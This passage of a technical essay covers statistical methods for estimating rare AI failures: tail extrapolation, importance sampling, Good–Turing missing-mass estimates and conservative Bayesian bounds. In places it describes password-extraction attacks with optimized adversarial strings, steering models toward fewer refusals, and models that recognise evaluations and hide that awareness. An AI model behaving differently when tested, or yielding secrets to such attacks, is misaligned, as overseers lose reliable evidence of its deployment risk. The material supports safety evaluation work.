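The next table shows this effect without random error. I drew each line through the exact scores that one run in 100 and one run in 1,000 exceed, then extended it to one in 100,000. The last column gives the line's estimate of the tail rate at the true one-in-100,000 score, where the correct answer is 1 × 10^−5.

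| Distribution of scores | Curvature term | Forecast score | True score | Tail rate from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 2), highest possible score 1 | Positive | 1.105 | 0.997 | 3.8 × 10^−4 |
| Normal | Positive | 4.62 | 4.26 | 2.9 × 10^−5 |
| Exponential | Zero | 11.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |
| Lognormal | Negative | 45 | 71 | 6.5 × 10^−8 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | Negative | 75 | 316 | 7 × 10^−17 |

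The errors are far from symmetric. A light tail makes the estimated rate a few times or a few dozen times too high, while a heavy tail can make it too low by many orders of magnitude. (For the Beta and Pareto distributions, Schwarzer and Niekum's curvature term captures only part of the error, and the remainder stays about as large as the rank term however large the test is.)

On the right scale, the logarithm of the tail probability can become linear in the score. Taking logarithms of Pareto scores does this by making them exponential, and the double logarithm in ψ has a similar purpose. But the evaluator has to choose the scale before seeing the extreme scores.

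A mixture extrapolates using the tail of its kernel instead of a straight line, so whether it overestimates or underestimates the true tail depends on whether the kernel's tail is too heavy or too light. Normal kernels underestimate any heavier tail far enough out, including the exponential tail, which a straight line fits exactly. Pareto kernels overestimate the far tail when their tail index is too small.

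### A missing component

The last term appears when deployment contains a rare, high-scoring kind of prompt that the test lacks. It is always subtracted, so it makes the forecast too low. The line may describe the common prompts perfectly without providing any information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum built this problem into an experiment they call the password game. They gave a language model a secret password with instructions never to reveal it, then tried to extract it with 935 prompts per password. Three of these prompts ended in strings of text that an algorithm had optimized against the model. A random test set of 44 prompts contained none of the three about 87% of the time, but the other 891 prompts almost always contained at least one.

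A Dirichlet process mixture allows for this case explicitly by giving weight to components not yet seen. With α = 1 and 44 scores, this weight averages 1/45, or 2.2%, about seven times the optimized prompts' 0.32% share. How much the unseen components add to the tail rate also depends on where the base distribution places their scores, which is a separate problem from estimating their total share. If it gives them a 10% chance of exceeding a threshold that all the optimized prompts exceed, their expected contribution is 0.22%, close to the truth. If it gives them a 0.1% chance, the contribution is about 140 times too small. The mixture therefore replaces an implicit zero with a number from the prior, and the test has no scores to correct it.

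The forecasts also failed on prompts that nobody had designed to defeat them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested them on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They based the risk score on the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the error showed no trend with model size.

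In one set, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 others. Since the rank term usually raises forecasts, heavy tails or kinds of prompt missing from the sample must have more than offset this effect.

This result is worse than Jones and colleagues' 34% rate of underestimates, probably because the prompts differ. They generated all the prompts for a substance with one language model and one instruction, while WildChat contains requests from many people with different aims. Deployment usually looks more like WildChat, so I would give the WildChat results more weight.

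### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If common prompts provide no information about rare ones, no method can forecast scores on the rare prompts from scores on the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the AI model to make these forecasts more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

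A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early run that had no safeguards and used the same split at every step, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a score's training signal only when following it would lower that score.

With this restriction, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for either ordinary training to lower the risk or a correction to the forecasts. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps, the factor was 14. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell about eightfold in the first experiment and fourfold in the second. In the grid experiment, training the agent to perform better reduced the squared error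 by a factor of 15, so the special training had no advantage on its own. When both methods included a correction fitted to earlier forecasts, the factor was 52 with the special training and 26 with the ordinary training.

Part of the gain comes from compressing the tail, since forecasts are easier when the highest scores lie close together. Training lowered the highest leak probabilities by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a later version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to roughly their original spread. An improvement factor of 185 then fell to 0.20, meaning the forecast had become worse by that measure.

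A gentler method limits how far the scores can move from their original values and how much the tail can shrink. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on WildChat, and most of this gain remained after the rescaling. The typical error therefore roughly halved, which is a modest improvement but involved little change to the model.

Training to straighten the tail might help other estimators too. In the later password game, the main method also improved five forecasting methods not used in training, including a generalized Pareto fit. Nobody has checked whether it helps a Dirichlet process mixture. The evaluator would still need to test for failures that the risk score misses. Schwarzer and Niekum's score covered only the first token of each answer, so they also sampled 8,064 longer answers from one model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of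 them, and the trained model in none.

### Making failures common and reweighting them

Importance sampling avoids the extrapolation by making failures common in the sample. The evaluator draws inputs or answers from an altered distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and weights each observed failure by its probability ratio p/q. If q makes every failing input 10,000 times as likely and 10 of 1,000 draws fail, the estimated failure rate is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 32%. Direct sampling would need about ten million runs for the same precision.

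Importance sampling works only if the sampling distribution q produces every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and two kinds of failure each account for half of it. If q makes the first kind 10,000 times as likely but leaves the second as rare as before, an evaluator taking 1,000 draws would see the second kind in only about one test in 2,000. In the other tests, the estimate would usually be about half the true rate. In that one test, the extra failure would add 0.001 to the estimate, about 1,000 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimate balances the many underestimates, but its results may look precise even when it misses a kind of failure.

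*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced this comparison of methods for language models. Wu and Hilton used small models with one to four layers and asked how often random inputs would make a chosen token (a word or part of one) the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using 4.3 billion samples, but gave each method only 65,536.

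Importance sampling performed best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. Both did better than direct sampling. One extrapolation method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, which makes it close to a mixture with a single normal kernel. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation because importance sampling requires the evaluator to find inputs that fail.

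Angell, Singhal and colleagues present the version for full answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026). They estimate how likely a model is to fail on each harmful request. They create a less safe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. They can also blend this version's predictions with the original model's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They then search for the combination that gives the least variable estimates.

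Angell and colleagues checked the method on five models and 313 requests, with 10,000 direct samples per request. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear in 10,000 samples less than 10% of the time, so the check provides little evidence about rarer failures. Because the method blends the original model with a less safe version, every answer the original can give has some chance of appearing, but that chance may be tiny for a harmful answer that both seldom give.

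Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their per-prompt estimates to predict the average and worst risk on new requests. A Dirichlet process mixture could also describe how risk varies across prompts.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. For one problem, 82% of a model's errors came from variants with the fraction 2/7. Their method samples variants, identifies the values that occur in failures, and makes those values more likely in the next round. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

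The 156-fold figure does not apply to failures that nobody has observed. If a round contains no failures, the sampling distribution stays the same, so the method has to find its first failures by chance. Kim and colleagues also excluded combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. Where the method worked, the true failure rates were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The clustering is still useful to anyone fitting a mixture model, because it shows that a single value in a prompt can create a separate component.

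Weighted ensembles leave the model and its inputs unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The original model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. The method then groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies those in rare groups and drops some in common ones. Suppose a partial answer with a weight of 0.01 is alone in a group that seems more likely to end in failure. Replacing it with 25 copies that each weigh 0.0004 lets the evaluator explore 25 continuations without changing the total weight.

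Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, although the grouping affects the variance. If early text gives no sign of the later failure, the method puts the copies in the wrong places and the evaluator may still see no failures. One advantage over importance sampling is that the evaluator can still use the same answers after changing the definition of failure, because the weights correct any bias toward the old definition.

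A hybrid approach measures failures where they are common and then extrapolates. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri create a series of models between a normal model and a version of it without the tendency to refuse. They find that the logarithm of the failure probability is roughly linear along this series, and they extend the line to the normal model to estimate its failure rate.

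This method separated prompts that failed at least once in 100,000 runs from those that never failed as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. The result only covers how prompts are ranked, so the estimated probabilities could still all be too high or too low by the same factor. The straight line is again an empirical assumption, but here it applies across models instead of prompts.

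Importance sampling, weighted ensembles and the hybrid approach produce more failures during the test than direct sampling would. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation for severe failures because deliberately causing many of them could be dangerous even in a test.

### Scoring the estimates

Comparing estimators requires a penalty for error, and the usual squared difference is nearly useless for tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million have the same squared error. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

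r − log r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula they fitted to known true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of losses that stay finite at zero. Each loss adds up the distance from the truth at every probability t between the truth and the estimate, weighted by (t + ε)^(−c). The small number ε keeps the total finite, and c sets the balance between penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At c = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. Larger values of c penalize underestimates more, and c = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito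 loss. For any c, an evaluator minimizes the expected loss by reporting an honest estimate of the probability.

How heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates can change which method ranks first. Parulekar and Liu's estimator, which moves towards failure through a series of intermediate thresholds, often did best when both errors were penalized equally. An older method by Wu and Hilton could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because the older method tends to overestimate.

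The same would apply to mixtures with different kernels. A heavy-tailed kernel that often gives rates ten times too high could score better than a normal kernel that is usually close but sometimes gives rates a thousand times too low. At c = 2, one thousandfold underestimate adds about as much loss as 700 tenfold overestimates. An evaluator should therefore choose the loss function before comparing the models.

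### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same assumption when they derive their error terms, and so does an evaluator who estimates the deployment failure rate from the tail of a mixture.

Small differences between the test and deployment distributions can matter a great deal for rare failures. If 0.1% of deployment prompts are of a kind the test distribution excludes, the two distributions are almost identical by most measures. But if the model fails on half of those prompts, they add one failure in 2,000 runs. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, the highest scores can differ by any amount even when the distributions are very close by standard measures of distance. In the password game, taking test prompts only from the mildest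 family and deployment prompts from the others raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Attackers also adapt their prompts to a model's answers, and a fixed test set can't capture this. Reweighting the test results to match deployment helps only with the kinds of prompts that the test includes.

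Even identical prompts may not be enough, because a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the think tank IAPS.

A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, the test results can understate its failure rate in deployment. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model recognizes 80% of evaluation runs as tests and never fails in those, while in deployment it suspects nothing. If 1,000 runs produced no failures, only about 200 of them would provide evidence about deployment, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. Fitting a mixture to all 1,000 risk scores would not help, because about 800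 of them would describe behaviour that users never see.

The evaluator could analyse the 200 runs separately if the model always revealed its suspicion. But Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. Such suspicion may also become harder to detect from outside. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected, in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

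## Estimating the share of failures of kinds not yet seen

A small test can miss a whole kind of failure, and a failure rate forecast from its scores is then likely to be too low. Evaluators who have recorded some failures can sort them into kinds and estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds not yet seen. It is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

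Suppose an evaluator has recorded 200 failures of an AI agent and sorted them into 40 kinds, such as deleting the wrong file or revealing a password. Twenty-five of these kinds appeared only once.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of observations whose kind appeared only once, here 25/200, or 0.125. I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Good's wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

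We can see why the estimate works by removing one failure from the record and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. That kind will be absent only if the evaluator saw it exactly once. If we repeat this for every failure, we find that 25 of the 200 would have been new.

The algebra is just as short. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n failures with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding up over all kinds gives the expected value of the estimate,

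Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1),

which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 failures. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n, or 0.005 here.

Random error is a bigger problem than bias. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimator is at most about 0.618/n, where n is the number of observed failures. With 200 failures, its typical error is at most about 0.056, and no estimator can guarantee a typical error below 0.035. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes an estimator with less bias, but its mean squared error is about the same as Good–Turing's because most of the error comes from variance.

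Intervals that hold for every distribution with 95% confidence are wider still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one that extends 0.36 on either side of the estimate. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives an upper bound alone, by adding √(2 log 20/n), or 0.17, to the share of observations that were the first of their kind (40/200). That bound is 0.37, three times the estimate.

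Multiplying the missing mass by the overall failure rate gives the rate of new kinds of failure. If the 200 failures came from 20,000 runs, the failure rate is 1% and new kinds occur in about 0.125% of runs. A billion runs would produce about 1.25 million failures of kinds the evaluator has never seen. The estimate doesn't show how many kinds these failures belong to or how serious they are.

Software testers also use Good–Turing when they have found no failures. *STADS* (2018) treats each program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to a test that has exposed no errors, because the first error would be a new behaviour.

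This bound is usually weak for rare failures. If 30 behaviours each appear exactly once in 1,000 runs without failures, the estimate is 3%, ten times the pass/fail bound. If no behaviour appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is not a safe upper bound.

### Two Bayesian counterparts

Under a Dirichlet process with a continuous base distribution, every new draw from the urn is a new kind. The expected missing mass is therefore

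α/(α + n),

which is 5/205, or 0.024, for α = 5. The number of kinds in the record has no effect. An evaluator would get 0.024 from 200 failures of a single kind and also from 200 failures of 200 different kinds.

The data can matter if the evaluator estimates α from them. The maximum likelihood estimate makes the expected number of kinds,

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1),

equal to the 40 observed. This gives α = 14.8 and a missing mass of 0.069. Even then, it makes no difference whether 25 of them appeared once or only five did.

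The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter, σ, between 0 and 1, which is the D in the stick-breaking rule for heavy-tailed mixtures. After n failures of k kinds, the next failure is

- of a new kind with probability (α + σk)/(α + n);
- of a kind already seen nᵢ times with probability (nᵢ − σ)/(α + n).

The rule subtracts σ from the count of each kind seen and adds the total, σk, to the weight for new kinds. With α = 5 and σ = 0.5, the missing mass is (5 + 20)/205, or 0.122, close to the Good–Turing estimate.

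*Bayesian nonparametric inference for discovery probabilities* (Arbel, Favaro and colleagues, 2015) shows that the posterior of the missing mass is Beta(α + σk, n − σk). *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Favaro, Nipoti and Teh, 2014) gives a formula for the expected missing mass after further failures. The table applies both results to the example, with σ = 0 for the Dirichlet process.

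| Prior | Missing mass after 200 failures | 95% credible interval | Expected after 2,000 | Expected after 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 5 | 0.024 | 0.008 to 0.049 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Dirichlet, α = 14.8 | 0.069 | 0.039 to 0.106 | 0.0073 | 0.00074 |
| Pitman–Yor, α = 5, σ = 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.081 to 0.170 | 0.039 | 0.012 |

The first and last intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same 200 failures. Each interval treats α and σ as known, which leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. The gap between the first and last estimates also widens as failures accumulate, from a factor of 5 after 200 failures to a factor of about 50 after 20,000.

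Good–Turing has no reliable counterpart for such long forecasts. After n observations, its extension, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts the number of new kinds in the next tn observations as tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …, where Φⱼ is the number of kinds seen j times. When t is above 1, the terms can grow rapidly. If 25 kinds appeared once, five appeared twice and three appeared three times, the first three terms for t = 9 are 225, −405 and 2,187.

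The Bayesian formulas also work for a failure-free record if the evaluator counts all passes as one kind and every other kind as a failure. With k = 1 and α = 1, the Dirichlet process gives a Beta(1, n) posterior for the failure rate. Its 95% credible bound equals the 95% confidence bound, about 3/n. The bound doesn't collapse towards zero because new kinds count as failures under the prior. A Pitman–Yor process with α = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives a bound of about 3.9/n.

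### Light tails and power laws

The priors give different estimates because they imply different frequencies for the rarer kinds. Under a Dirichlet process, the frequencies fall off roughly geometrically, so a few dozen kinds account for nearly all failures. Under a Pitman–Yor process, the frequency of the j-th most common kind falls as j^(−1/σ), or 1/j² for σ = 0.5, which leaves many rare kinds to discover. The number of kinds in n failures grows like α log n under the Dirichlet process and like n^σ under the Pitman–Yor process.

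Favaro and colleagues prove that under a Pitman–Yor process the share of kinds seen exactly once approaches σ as the sample grows. So for large samples, σk is close to the number of kinds seen once, and the Bayesian estimate is close to Good–Turing. In the example, 25 of the 40 kinds appeared once, a share of 0.625. Setting σ = 0.625 and α = 0 reproduces the Good–Turing estimate of 0.125 exactly.

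The number of kinds seen once can also show that a prior fits poorly. A Dirichlet process with α = 14.8 predicts about 14 such kinds in 200 failures, well below the 25 observed. Counting the kinds in random subsets of the record is another check. On average, a random half of the failures would miss 12 or 13 of the 25 kinds seen once, and so contain at most about 27 kinds. The fitted Dirichlet process predicts 31.

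Nobody seems to have established which pattern language model failures follow. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that, within one field of application, the number of recurring kinds of failure grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed. A Dirichlet process implies the same growth. But the paper acknowledges that testing this requires counting the kinds found in subsamples of different sizes, which it does not do. Until someone runs that test for a given system, assuming a light tail is less cautious than assuming a heavy one.

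When frequencies follow a power law, the Pitman–Yor and Dirichlet process estimates differ widely. Favaro and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 from a distribution in which the j-th kind has a probability proportional to j^(−1.5). In the five samples they report, the true missing mass was between 0.092 and 0.100. The Pitman–Yor estimates, with α and σ fitted by maximum likelihood, ranged from 0.087 to 0.107, and Good–Turing did about equally well. The first sample contained 136 kinds and had a true missing mass of 0.098, but a Dirichlet process fitted to it would give 0.041.

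Arbel and colleagues ran a similar test with a heavier tail. The Pitman–Yor intervals were about 0.06 wide and contained the true value in four of five samples. The Good–Turing intervals were nearly five times as wide and contained it in all five. Five samples are too few to measure coverage, and the true distribution was a power law, which favours the Pitman–Yor prior.

Han and colleagues estimate the distribution of frequencies from the data instead of choosing between these priors. Their method beat Good–Turing on English text and US census data. However, it estimates the probability of each outcome on a known list, and evaluators have no such list for AI failures.

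### Why no estimator works for every distribution

An error of 0.05 is tolerable if the missing mass is 0.125, but not if it is one in a million. For rare events, the evaluator needs a small relative error, but no estimator can guarantee one for every distribution, just as none can for the tail rate beyond the highest score. Mossel and Ohannessian prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that for any estimator, there is a distribution on which the relative error exceeds a fixed margin with at least a fixed probability at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

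The proof begins with kinds whose probabilities halve at each step, then splits each rare kind into a pair, with a quarter of its probability on one member and three quarters on the other. Suppose a sample contains every kind from the steps before some pair, the first member of that pair, and no other kinds. If the pair has total probability q, all later pairs together also have probability q. The missing mass is therefore 1.75q if the unseen member is the larger one and 1.25q if it is the smaller one. The same sample can arise in both cases, so the estimator must give the same number for both and is wrong by at least 17% in one of them.

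The proof shows only that such samples occur in at least about 2 in 10,000 tests. It therefore rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that estimates are usually poor.

Good–Turing reaches a small relative error if the expected number of kinds seen once grows without limit, as it does with power-law frequencies. Under a Dirichlet process, the expected number levels off near α, so collecting more failures does not help. With α = 5, the evaluator would see about five kinds once however long the test ran, and the standard deviation of that number alone is about 45% of its mean. Light tails can be learned if their exact shape is known. Mossel and Ohannessian show this for geometric frequencies, where the evaluator only has to estimate one ratio.

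### Recent uses in machine learning

Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to predict a failure rate directly. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

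The formal bound, which holds with 99% confidence, is weaker because it subtracts (35 + 6 log N)/√N for sampling error, where N is the number of training examples. For a million examples, this term is about 0.12, which lowers the bound from 20% to about 8%. Two further terms reduce the bound if the model is poorly calibrated or if there are few possible wrong answers.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the missing mass to include states that a model has seen too rarely. Their blind-spot mass is the total probability of the states that appear fewer than τ times in the data, which equals the missing mass when τ = 1. They applied it to recordings from wearable motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions, where a state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. In both cases, the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 was about 0.95.

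Pal and colleagues present this as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated the results from observed frequencies. An unseen state has an observed frequency of zero, so their calculation would always give a missing mass of zero at τ = 1. At τ = 5, it gives the share of observations in states seen one to four times. Good–Turing would also include states seen five times, so the reported figures are probably somewhat low.

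The agreement between the two fields is also less striking than it looks. For the hospital data, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising for such a small sample and such detailed codes. For the sensor data, Pal and colleagues divided tilt and movement intensity into finer bins than in their main analysis. The 1,674 recordings must have fallen into at least 397 states to give the same figure.

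In a public data set with two people and 14 activities, increasing the number of states from 14 to 44 and then to 78 raised the blind-spot mass each time. The recordings overlapped, so neighbouring ones often shared a state. Good–Turing assumes independent observations, and this repetition makes fewer states appear only once than if the observations were independent.

A large blind-spot mass doesn't imply a high failure rate. Pal and colleagues derive a ceiling on accuracy by averaging a model's accuracy on common and rare states. The ceiling is below 100% only if the model does badly on the rare states, and a model that generalizes well may not.

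*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) addresses the random error in the number of kinds seen once. Its correction moves the Good–Turing estimate towards 0.5, and moves it further when kinds seen once account for more of the observed probability. With the paper's settings, the example's estimate of 0.125 would rise to between 0.127 and 0.131.

The paper suggests language models as an application but doesn't test the method on AI failures. Its 360 experiments use artificial distributions and word counts from Shakespeare and Google's text collection. The only example with a language model uses 15 answers to a question about oil producers, which had six different meanings. In that example, the correction changed the estimated missing mass from 0.200 to 0.204, against an assumed true value of 0.210. On the Zipf distributions, a family of power laws, the corrected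 and original estimates never differed by more than 0.001 on the paper's combined measure of error and variability.

In the same tests, the Pitman–Yor process did much worse than Good–Turing with 200 draws from a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, scoring 0.402 on that measure against 0.095 (lower is better). Favaro and colleagues had found the two about equally accurate when they fitted α and σ to each sample. Vipulanandan and colleagues do not report their values of α and σ, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Their distributions also had a limited number of kinds, whereas a Pitman–Yor process always gives some probability to a new kind.

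### Deciding what counts as one kind

All these estimates depend on how the evaluator sorts the failures into kinds. If an agent deletes the wrong spreadsheet and later the wrong photograph, one evaluator might count one kind of failure and another might count two. The next table uses the same 200 failures and changes only the sorting.

| How the evaluator sorts the failures | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Good–Turing | Dirichlet, α = 5 | Dirichlet, α fitted | Pitman–Yor, α = 5, σ = 0.5 |
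|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures as one kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 24 of the kinds seen once merged into 12 pairs | 28 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.093 |
| Original sorting | 40 | 25 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| One kind with 30 failures split into 30 kinds | 69 | 55 | 0.275 | 0.024 | 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Every failure as its own kind | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.512 |

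A reasonable evaluator might merge pairs of rare kinds or split one common kind, and the Good–Turing estimate differs by a factor of 55 between these two choices. The Dirichlet process with a fixed α gives the same estimate for both, but only because its calculation doesn't use the sorting of failures into kinds.

Each Good–Turing figure can be a sound estimate for its own definition of a kind. The next failure may be likely to involve a file type that the agent has never deleted before, but very unlikely to involve a new cause. Evaluators should choose a definition that suits the decision, for example by separating failures that need different safeguards. They should choose it before seeing the failures, because otherwise they could merge rare kinds until the estimate looked reassuring. Pal and colleagues point out that merging kinds can only lower their measure, so a coarse sorting gives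 a lower bound on the result for a finer one.

Labelling errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If an automatic labeller gives each of 5% of failures its own meaningless label, it adds about ten kinds seen once to the record of 200 failures and raises the Good–Turing estimate by up to 0.05. Collecting more failures would not remove this error, because the labeller would keep creating false kinds at the same rate.

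Maurer's approach uses the distance between failures instead of sorting them into kinds. A failure counts as new if it lies further than r from every earlier one, and the Good–Turing estimate becomes the share of failures further than r from all the others. An evaluator could measure distances between embeddings of the failure reports and plot the estimate for a range of r to show how it depends on that choice. Someone still has to decide which r matters.

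With distances, unlike with separate kinds, a single rare point can also remove nearly all the missing mass. Maurer gives a high-dimensional example in which nearly all points lie far from each other but close to one rare central point. The missing mass is almost 1 until the sample includes the central point, and then it drops to zero. With embeddings, a vaguely worded failure report that resembles all the others could have the same effect, so the evaluator should check whether removing any single report changes the estimate sharply.

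## Bounds that hold for a whole set of priors

Evaluators can rarely justify every detail of a prior, and when testing finds no failures, those details can determine the estimate. Suppose a developer can justify 90% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The prior Beta(1, 23,025) fits that statement, but it also implies a probability of one in 10 billion that the rate exceeds one in 1,000, a claim the developer never justified.

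One remedy is to state only the beliefs the evaluator can defend, consider every prior consistent with them, and report the worst result.

### The worst prior for a clean record

Reliability engineers call this method conservative Bayesian inference. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate p is at most ε, and let b be a larger bound that the evaluator wants to claim. After n clean runs, the posterior confidence that p is at most b is A/(A + B). Here A adds up the prior probability of each rate up to b times (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean record at that rate, and B does the same for rates above b. The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as possible:

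1. A probability of θ has to lie between 0 and ε. A clean record is least likely at the top of that range, so the worst prior puts it all at ε.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Any part of it at or below b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above b.
3. Among rates above b, a clean record is most likely just above b, so the remainder goes there.

The worst-case posterior confidence is therefore

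θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The table uses ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001.

| Prior confidence θ | Worst-case confidence after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3,270 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 5,710 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The ordinary pass/fail test needs 2,995 clean runs for the same bound, so the conservative method needs fewer when θ is above about 0.56. For θ = 0.9, the probability that the rate exceeds one in 1,000 is 4.3% under the worst prior and one in 27 billion under the Beta prior above. Almost all of that difference comes from the Beta prior's shape.

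Writing the result as odds separates the prior from the test:

posterior odds = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − b))^n.

In the example, 1,000 clean runs multiply the odds by 2.46. If ε is one in 10 million and b is one in a million, the same runs multiply the odds by only 1.0009. To finish with 95% confidence in the lower bound, the evaluator would have to start with 94.996%.

The method also can't support any bound below ε, however long the test runs. The stated belief allows all the prior probability to lie at ε or above, so the worst-case confidence in a smaller rate is zero.

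### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

Bishop and colleagues introduced the conservative approach in 2011 for conventional safety software. The formula above comes from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), which extended the approach to records that contain failures. Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The human rate was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and the engineering goal ε was 100 times lower.

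The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, and 476 million with 10%. The 90% confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. A large language model seldom has a backup that covers everything it might do, so 90% would be harder to defend.

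A single failure changes the calculation drastically. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, considers a bound of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles and a record with one fatality. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 3.88 billion even with θ = 0.9. The favourable part of the worst prior is now at the lowest rate that the evaluator considers possible, instead of at ε, because a nearly perfect car would almost never have produced the fatality. Zhao and colleagues set that lowest rate at 10^−15 per mile. If it were zero, one fatality would reduce the confidence to zero permanently.

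The same happens in the smaller example. With θ = 0.9 and a lowest possible rate of one in a billion, one failure raises the required number of runs from 830 to about 14,600. Each tenfold reduction in the lowest possible rate adds another 2,300 runs.

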